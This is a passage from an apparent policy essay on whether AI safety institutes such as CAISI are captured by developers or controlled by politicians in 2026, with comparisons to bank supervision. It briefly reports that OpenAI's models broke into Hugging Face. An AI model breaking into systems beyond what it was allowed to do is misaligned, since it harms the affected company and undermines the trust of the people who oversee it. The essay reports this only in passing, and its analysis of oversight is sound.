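If the developer also needs the institute's approval to launch, cutting off the testers would hurt the developer, so p falls. At p = 0.1 the expected loss from publishing is 4, and the institute publishes. But an institute that finds a fault in a model it has already approved may damage its own reputation by admitting the mistake. If that damage is 7, the benefit of publishing falls from 10 to 3, which is less than the expected loss of 4, so the institute stays silent again. Developers would also have more reason to seek the favour of an institute whose approval they need.

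American developers already need something from their government, though not from its testers. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen security. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), a person familiar with the administration's talks with the industry says companies take part in voluntary testing to be in the government's "good graces". That dependence should make developers slower to walk away, but it helps an honest evaluator only if the politicians who hold the power want the evaluator to be honest.

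### The framework of August 2026

The largest test so far of private dealing between the US government and the developers began that same month. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" for examining "covered frontier models". Under the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, had only a consulting role.

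Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can, for example, protect critical infrastructure. Most press accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

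A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The final figure was 30 days, about four-fifths of the way from the government's number to the industry's. This is the closest evidence on the public record to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because it includes an industry request and a shift towards it. It still falls short, because Trump had shelved the May draft and condemned "overly burdensome regulation" at the start of the signed order, so he may have wanted a shorter review anyway. Nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better, either.

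Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that must approve new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the signed order forbid that approach. The companies did have a respectable reason to want a settled procedure. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained of inconsistent safety reviews.

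Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House then presented the finished version to companies at a staff-level meeting on 4 August. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. But a source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have had to work largely from memory.

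Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but that it defines neither condition clearly. One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to telling companies that they would know a frontier model when they were making one. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If that is right, the framework would restrict the use of powerful unreleased models inside companies, which earlier proposals had largely neglected, and it would be hard to argue that this favours the industry. Officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review and have encouraged companies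 to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers can therefore examine a realistic product but have little time to get anything changed.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It also states that nothing in it restricts such models once they are released. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to suit Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. The omission makes practical sense, because the makers of these models have no wish to please Washington and a review cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But it also means that the review does not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

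Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had decided not to publish any of this. The threshold for covered models is classified. The public does not know who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign body such as UK AISI could be one. The framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release, although OpenAI had just admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The industry sent back proposed changes to the draft, but these are unpublished too, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies asked for that omission. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished.

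People who otherwise want different things complained about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants the work done by a civilian agency, where outsiders can question it. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, complained that the public can neither judge the benchmarks nor see who is shaping the framework.

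The administration has said little in reply. Its general position, stated in the executive order, is that working closely with industry gets the best and most secure technology into use quickly. When Axios asked about the text, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* also reported that officials planned a public event to promote the framework, which the public could not read.

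National security is a fair reason to hide the hacking benchmark and the threshold from foreign governments. But secrecy cannot stop developers from building models that sit just below the threshold, because they are among the few people with whom the government may share it. The order also never classified the definitions, the reviewers' duties or any rules on conflicts of interest, so national security does not justify hiding them. Judging by the leaks alone, the companies helped to edit a framework that the public cannot hold them to. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testing is weak, because they cannot see what the reviewers do.

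### Do the rules shut out rivals?

Thierer objects that the same framework will prove too heavy. He told Semafor that the administration was heading for "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach, through a "de facto licensing regime". The order forbids licensing, but a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice if companies fear the consequences of staying out. That fear would be reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

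R Street applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to how such rules arise. The theory is named after supporters of American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competition. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, and on this theory the bootleggers are large companies that would benefit from costly rules. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, similarly argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents, who can exploit them for economic or political advantage. Both arguments give reasons to expect capture of regulation, but they have little bearing on institutes that issue no rules, unless a test result or the mere fact of a test comes to work like a licence.

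Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights are also unsure whether they could submit a model. Semafor reported a concern that firms that never received a briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Large developers may also gain an advantage by helping to choose which trusted partners, such as security firms or utilities, get the strongest models first. They can use that choice to reward their friends, and no published rule forbids it.

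There are good reasons to doubt that incumbents wrote the framework to keep rivals out. Its burdens fall on the most advanced closed models, which the large developers make, while companies with less advanced systems will probably escape them. Some people told Nolan that firms trying to catch up could therefore benefit. In Stigler's trucking and airline cases, by contrast, a newcomer without a permit could not operate at all. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, also had staff at the meetings, so the companies there did not all have the same interests.

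The three experts who raised competition with Wei and colleagues give little support to the market critics. One thought that AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation as a barrier because they had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, a reason that is weaker now. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of building a frontier model already keeps nearly everyone out. That is still a good argument against the claim that the framework stops new frontier developers from appearing, but a weaker one against the smaller firms' complaint about losing customers. A company can adapt an existing open model for far less than a billion dollars and then lose a sale because its product lacks a government test.

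That complaint can at least be tested. If hospitals, banks or federal purchasing offices began to require a government review that open models cannot get, voluntary testing would have become the kind of barrier Stigler described. No published evidence shows that they have done so. For now, the better-supported criticism is that a few companies helped draft the rules and know what is in them, while their competitors and the public must rely on leaks.

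## The case that political control is the greater danger

Other observers worry more about the officials who oversee the testers than about the companies. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can withhold its next model, but the officials who run the department can, without anyone's consent, replace the institute's director, cut its budget, delete its web pages and forbid its next report. CAISI is especially exposed because no statute sets out its duties. Transformer therefore argues that writing the centre into law, as a House bill would do, would help insulate it from political influence.

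The argument rests largely on what happened to CAISI in 2026. Officials have confirmed some of those events, but accounts of others, including the order to stop publishing, come from unnamed sources.

### The director and the deleted announcement

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him almost at once. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still going through the hiring process. The department confirmed the change and named Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, as the new director.

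The department did not say why it had changed its mind. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply-chain risk. A legitimate worry about researchers judging a former employer's models would apply equally to OpenAI, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. If the Post is right, the White House rejected a tester because his former employer was out of favour.

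The next episode was the deletion of the 5 May announcement of CAISI's new agreements. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported on 11 May that the link led to an error message and then to CAISI's own site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House responded to her questions. The deletion is certain, but the explanation comes from unnamed sources, who told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

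That explanation is plausible. In the announcement, NIST presented CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the order of 2 June gave the leading roles to other departments and the NSA. CAISI kept testing models, so the agreements probably survived. The White House seems to have withdrawn a public statement about who was in charge.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The reported motive was concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.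 Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Gold's sources said CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

Members of both parties took the reports seriously. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) accepted the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the changes of director, the deletion and the publishing ban. In November the White House did not answer specific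 questions from the Associated Press about the centre.

The ban was not total. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, CAISI judged the Chinese model roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released half a year earlier. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models best at hacking reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

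Both reports look like sound technical work. The choice of which models to write about was enough to make them suit American companies, without anyone shading a result. The scores also show that the American models were much more dangerous at hacking than Kimi K3 once the testers had switched off their safeguards, but the summary emphasizes Kimi K3's weaker performance and its failure to refuse harmful tasks.

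The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026) cites a report that the centre has dropped this subject from its latest evaluations. If so, the restrictions also stopped work the administration had ordered. That makes it harder to believe that officials were simply collecting bad news about China, and suggests confusion or excessive caution more than a plan.

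### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The export controls of June 2026 gave CAISI an obvious chance to be useful. The government said people could get around the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the government was overreacting and had no technical basis for its actions. Government testing bodies exist to settle such disputes, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline.

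According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision. The Commerce Department formally imposed the controls, but Transformer attributes them to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Bessent and Cairncross in the same weeks. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the ban "chaotic".

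After nearly three weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, as NDTV reported. CAISI may have had more influence at this stage. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) says Lutnick's department led the technical talks, and Transformer mentions technical meetings between Fall and Anthropic. The evidence that officials ignored CAISI comes mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. CAISI has not published its results, so outsiders cannot check whether they supported the ban.

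The administration's next intervention also bypassed the centre. In late June two White House offices, one of them Cairncross's, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes this account to one unnamed source and calls the request the first of its kind before a launch.

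Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) attributed the news to two unnamed sources, but the Commerce Department confirmed on the record that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in after Fall's departure. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall, but the evidence that it forced out Burns is much stronger.

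### Britain's testers lose early access

In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model, Sandle reported. On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and the White House did not reply to either outlet, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

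Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this argument. When the company announced Mythos 5.1, it said only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The often-quoted 17 days is the time between the two newspaper stories. The interruption probably lasted longer, because by 25 September Kelly was already describing Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

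The American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared new models with partners. That could justify a short delay in access for every foreign body. The official also said the request came "because they're American companies", which is more a claim to control access than a security argument.

As far as outsiders know, the request had no legal force, but Anthropic appears to have complied. Three months earlier, the same government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can cut off an evaluator's access, even if the evaluator is in another country, by pressuring the companies that supply the models.

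### Security, influence and money

In autumn 2026, CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story cited two former government officials, who feared repercussions for current staff. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes that harder to detect, because it may leave no written order for a congressional committee to demand.

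Others favour closer ties, arguing that they could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and Transformer arrives at about $15 million for 2026 by adding a federal loan. After June, their hope is reasonable, because independence is of little use to a testing body that nobody consults when the government takes a model off the market.

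Britain offers some support for this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. By these measures it is closer to power than CAISI has been, yet it publishes far more, including findings that embarrass companies whose products the government uses. When it lost access, a minister got that access restored. So closeness to power need not by itself silence an evaluator. The danger comes when the people who receive the findings first can also decide whether to share them.

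There is also a democratic argument for some political control. Voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and a president may fairly tell a small office to study hacking before bias, or Chinese models before American ones. Openly directing what testers study is different from suppressing what they find. No published account describes an official changing a result. If the Journal's sources are right, though, the June order does amount to control over publication. Burns's removal and the export controls show politicians choosing personnel and disregarding advice, which may weaken an evaluator without directing its findings.

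The security reason for secrecy applies to CAISI too. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish its findings, accepts that hostile states may try to steal or corrupt American systems. But the government allowed publication of the July report on Kimi K3, which included scores for the hacking ability of American models. UK AISI had published similar scores for Mythos Preview in April. If those scores were safe to release, security can hardly justify withholding all of CAISI's findings.

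### Favoured and disfavoured companies

Political control, like capture by industry, can keep safety findings from the public. Suppose CAISI finds the same fault in models from two companies, one in favour at the White House and one out of favour. Officials who control publication could release only the finding about the disfavoured company. The published report would be accurate, but the public would draw a false conclusion about which company to trust. If officials released neither finding, the favoured company would escape embarrassment, and the disfavoured one could not use an independent test to answer exaggerated accusations.

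Anthropic may have been in that second position in June. A published CAISI report could have shown whether the company or the government was right about Fable 5's safeguards. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the controls addressed a real danger, punished a company that had defied the Pentagon, or did both. Outsiders would know even less if officials protected a company without publishing a report, because no model would disappear from the market to draw their attention.

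There is little sign that the companies asked for the interference of 2026. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the order to stop publishing became known, and Gold reports that much of the industry wants the centre to be its main contact in government. It is less clear whether any company sought the export controls. Rivals stood to gain from three weeks without Anthropic's best models, and Transformer reports that business leaders were among those who influenced the decision. No published account shows that a rival lobbied for the controls to hurt Anthropic, but if one did, the case would resemble the exclusion of rivals that Stigler described, with a safety concern as the pretext.

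The public record of 2026 therefore contains better evidence of interference by American officials than by companies. This may be partly because interference by officials is easier to see. Reporters cover dismissals and deleted web pages, and rival officials leak against each other, but a developer's quiet suggestion about the wording of a report would probably never become public.

Political control may also change where companies apply pressure. A developer gains much more from access to the few officials who decide whether its next model can go on sale than from winning over testers who cannot publish and whom nobody consults. Safeguards that apply only to the testers would miss that kind of lobbying. Barring CAISI's staff from later industry jobs, for example, would not have restored the deleted announcement or lifted the June order.

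## Does closeness to firms soften supervisors? Evidence from banking

AI safety institutes are too young for anyone to measure whether working closely with developers has made them lenient, but bank supervisors have worked closely and in secret with banks for decades. Economists have compared supervisors' decisions across thousands of banks, and a few insiders have described how the job changes the people who do it.

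### How bank supervision works

Prudential supervision aims to keep banks solvent and able to repay their depositors. Three federal agencies share this work in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, divide up the state-chartered banks and supervise them alongside state officials. The Fed also oversees the companies that own banks.

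Examiners read a bank's loan files, risk models and board papers, and question its managers. They visit small banks every 12 or 18 months. At the largest banks, resident examiners work all year, often at desks in the bank's building.

Examiners rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known by their initials as CAMELS. A bad rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can delay a merger. When examiners find a particular weakness, they usually send the bank a private demand to fix it, called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). A bank that ignores the demand risks a lower rating, limits on its dividends or growth, and eventually a formal order.

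Nearly all of this is confidential supervisory information, the legal term for what supervisors learn and conclude about a bank. The law bars both supervisors and banks from publishing it, so a bank may not advertise a good rating, and an investor cannot find out that a bank has thirty unanswered demands. Supervisors fear that news of a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. They also expect managers to be franker with examiners who will keep quiet. Defenders of private AI testing make the same argument about developers.

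It is hard to find a closer precedent for AI safety institutes. Both kinds of official study unpublished material, rely on the firm's staff to explain it, and settle most problems before the public hears of them. But the two differ in ways that limit how far the lessons of banking apply:

| | Bank supervisors | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Examiners have a legal right to a bank's records | Developers choose what to share, and when |
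| Power to correct | Binding orders, limits on dividends and growth | Advice |
| Track record | Decades of ratings, which researchers can compare with later losses and failures | A few years of tests, with no agreed measure of a failure |
| Public money at risk | A government fund insures deposits and pays out when a bank fails | No fund insures against harm from a model |

Bank examiners who go easy on a bank do so despite having legal authority over it. AI testers lack that authority, so they are probably more exposed to the same pressures. But banks have more reason than developers to try to soften their examiners, because examiners can directly cost them money.

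Deposit insurance also helps expose bad supervision. When a bank fails and the expected loss to the insurance fund is large, the supervising agency's inspector general must investigate how the agency handled the bank. No comparable rule requires an investigation when an AI safety institute misses a dangerous flaw.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of Wall Street's largest firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to study what its supervisors had got wrong. Beim's 2009 report was an internal draft that later became public.

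Several people had told Beim that supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less aggressive in finding and following up problems. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote and refused when senior New York Fed officers asked him to remove it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Bloomberg News' *Plan To Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* reports that resident examiners needed good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and that many believed avoiding confrontation would help. The examiners were being polite to people whose help they needed, and nobody had bribed or misled them. This comes closer to what Kwak means by cultural capture than anything yet known about AI testing.

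Beim also found a cause inside the New York Fed. Examiners were afraid to speak up, and higher officials watered down findings in search of consensus. That could happen even without contact between examiners and bankers. Beim's evidence came from people looking back after a disaster, when it was easy to see which warnings should have been stronger, so it cannot show how much of the softness came from the banks and how much from the examiners' bosses.

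The New York Fed then hired a group of specialist examiners, among them Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules. It placed her inside Goldman Sachs and fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming that her superiors had retaliated because she refused to drop a negative finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. A judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, because the facts did not fit the statute she had relied on, according to ProPublica.

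In September 2014, journalists published extracts from 46 hours of meetings that Segarra had secretly recorded. Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) summed up the extracts as showing an institution at times reluctant to push Goldman hard and unsure of its own authority. In one episode, examiners worried about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. They questioned Goldman, took no action, and congratulated themselves on "putting them through their paces", according to Fortune's *How Wall Street defies regulation* (2014). Segarra complained that information at the Fed would "end up in a vacuum".

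The New York Fed replied, in a statement quoted by PBS, that it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds". Goldman said that its approach to conflicts had long been comprehensive and that Segarra had applied to work there three times without success. Beim supported her account of the culture, telling a Senate hearing that the recordings "illustrated in Technicolor" what he had found in 2009.

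The recordings are valuable because most of the speakers did not know that anyone would hear them. But one party to a lawsuit made them, at one bank, and journalists chose the extracts. Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* reports the biggest complication, which is that other Fed officials rejected her conclusion. The committee may have been protecting the bank or correcting a mistake, and outsiders cannot check because the file is confidential. No published evidence shows that Goldman asked for Segarra's removal, so her case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

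### Silicon Valley Bank and its two reviews

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The Fed, its main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct within weeks.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that examiners found weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. From 2017 to 2021, they had rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity strong, while its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *'Unflinching'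 Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank's downfall* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed, three times the average for similar banks.

The reviewers blamed slow habits more than friendliness. Staff kept collecting evidence until everyone agreed. When a new team took over the bank in 2021, it started from the good rating the bank had earned as a smaller firm, which made a downgrade harder. The reviewers also blamed policy, because from 2019 the Fed had eased its rules for banks of this size and its leaders had put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks and on making supervisors prove their case. Some staff became reluctant to press their concerns. Others did not want to appear to apply big-bank standards early, given what policymakers had told them.

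In a companion chapter, the Federal Reserve connected the failure with Beim's report, which it called "never formally completed". It also cited a 2011 study by its inspector general of 35 small banks that failed between 2009 and 2011, where many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late. The same fault had thus appeared at giant Wall Street firms, small banks and a mid-sized lender in California. Relationships between examiners and bankers must have differed a great deal across these institutions, so closeness is unlikely to explain all the cases.

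The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the 2023 review was essentially a self-assessment that supervisory staff wrote in a hurry. The inspector general's report of September 2023 did not blame a less assertive culture under Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. Michelle Bowman, who now holds that post, had wanted an outside review since June 2023, and in 2026 the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling to carry one out. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that the earlier review had a limited scope and that distance from the events would allow a more objective one.

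Bowman announced Starling's initial findings on 18 September 2026. Supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the bank's weaknesses as early as March 2022. Examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong, and they were unsure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the easing of rules had not caused the delays, and noted that Quarles had left office in October 2021, before the problems were at their most visible. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the review "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". Once (2026) reports all of this in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*.

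The date of Quarles's departure is a weak defence, because staff do not drop a policy the day its sponsor leaves. The inspector general's silence on the point is a stronger defence. But outsiders cannot weigh the new evidence, because the Fed has not released Starling's full report and the firm cannot share it without the Fed's permission. There may also be little new evidence so far. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the initial findings as a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. According to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July, Starling had trouble getting interviews with former officials and asked for an extension to January 2027.

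Both reviews therefore found that supervisors saw the danger and hesitated. They differ on whether orders from the top made the hesitation worse, and each came from an official with a stake in that question. A review of an AI safety institute that missed something serious would have the same problem, because the institute's political superiors would probably choose the investigators and control the records.

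### Examiners who take turns at the same bank

Case studies of disasters leave out the banks that strict supervision saved, so they need to be checked against statistical comparisons. These comparisons are difficult because an agency that gives many bad ratings may be strict, or may just supervise bad banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) gets around this problem by using a feature of American law. State and federal examiners take turns at most state-chartered banks, on a schedule that neither the bank nor the examiners choose. The same bank, with largely the same loans, therefore gets a rating from a state team one year and a federal team the next. If one kind of team is regularly harsher, the difference must come from the examiners. The data covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better.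 Amit Seru, one of the economists, said that the results held when they added weaker banks, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks when federal examiners were in charge, which suggests that they had been slow to admit losses under state examiners. States that were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures and more banks in trouble. In a later version of the work, Agarwal and colleagues also found that leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe distress at that bank.

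Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation as the work went on. In 2012 they wrote that capture by the industry could account for some of the differences between states. By April 2013, according to their posted abstract, they had found no support for what they called the "corruption hypothesis", which includes the idea that state examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. They attributed the leniency to state regulators' smaller budgets and staffs and their concern for the local economy, and kept that conclusion in the article they published in 2014.

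A state official may be lenient with a struggling local bank so that it keeps lending to local shops and farms. The bank benefits without asking for anything, so this is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. It still harms the public, because a national fund bears the loss if the bank later fails.

Two of the four economists worked for Federal Reserve banks when the first version appeared, and the results reflected well on their employer. The state regulators' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the four its comments that March. The fixed schedule protects well against this kind of bias, since nobody could assign the easy banks to the federal side. But state and federal examiners differ in their pay, training, workload and political masters as well as in their closeness to the banks, so the gap between them reflects all of these differences together.

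### Closed offices and an abolished agency

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, tested closeness more directly. The OCC, based in Washington, supervised banks through more than 60 field offices. In *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the economists explained that local examiners can collect information more easily but may also become captured and treat banks more gently than headquarters would like. If capture were the stronger force, closing a local office should make its banks more cautious.

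Banks took more risk after nearby supervisors left. When a field office closed, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, which made them more likely to fail. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found the same pattern in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, and showed that it led to larger loan losses and more failures in the crisis of 2008 and 2009. They also found that nearby supervisors had got banks to set money aside for bad loans sooner, limited large cash payouts, and given advice that improved banks' returns relative to risk.

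These results count heavily against the idea that closeness does more harm than good, but they cover only moderate closeness. An examiner who drives over from a nearby office isn't as close to a bank as one who works in its building for years. Closing an office also leaves the remaining staff with further to travel and more banks to cover, so some of the added risk may come from fewer hours of examination rather than greater distance.

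Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of how supervisors spent their time. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each district get more attention than their size and riskiness alone would explain. If two banks each have $20 billion in assets, but one is the largest in its district and the other is in a district with many larger banks, the first will get more of its supervisors' time for reasons that have little to do with how it runs its business.

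Hirtle and colleagues matched banks in this way and found that those that received more supervisory attention had safer loans, less volatile results and smaller losses in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. The three economists worked at the New York Fed, so they too were reporting good news about their employer, but their result agrees with the evidence from the office closures. Together, these studies make it hard to argue that time spent with a bank softens supervisors on average, even if it softened some of those at Goldman Sachs.

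A whole agency can be soft, however. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw thrifts, lenders that specialise in savings accounts and home loans. Lenders could choose the OTS as their supervisor by taking a thrift charter, and their fees funded the agency. Congress abolished the OTS after the 2008 crisis and gave its work to other federal agencies. The change affected a tenth of all American deposit-taking institutions, according to an earlier version of *The death of a regulator*.

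Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, confirmed that the new supervisors were stricter. Lending to small businesses by former OTS institutions rose by roughly 10 per cent, although bankers often warn that strict supervision restricts credit. The increase came mainly from institutions with plenty of capital, especially those that changed their management practices after the switch. Granja and Leuz conclude that a strict supervisor can push a firm to correct bad management, which then lets it lend more. They did not measure how close the OTS had been to its thrifts, but they provide evidence that its leniency had not helped the industry.

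### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

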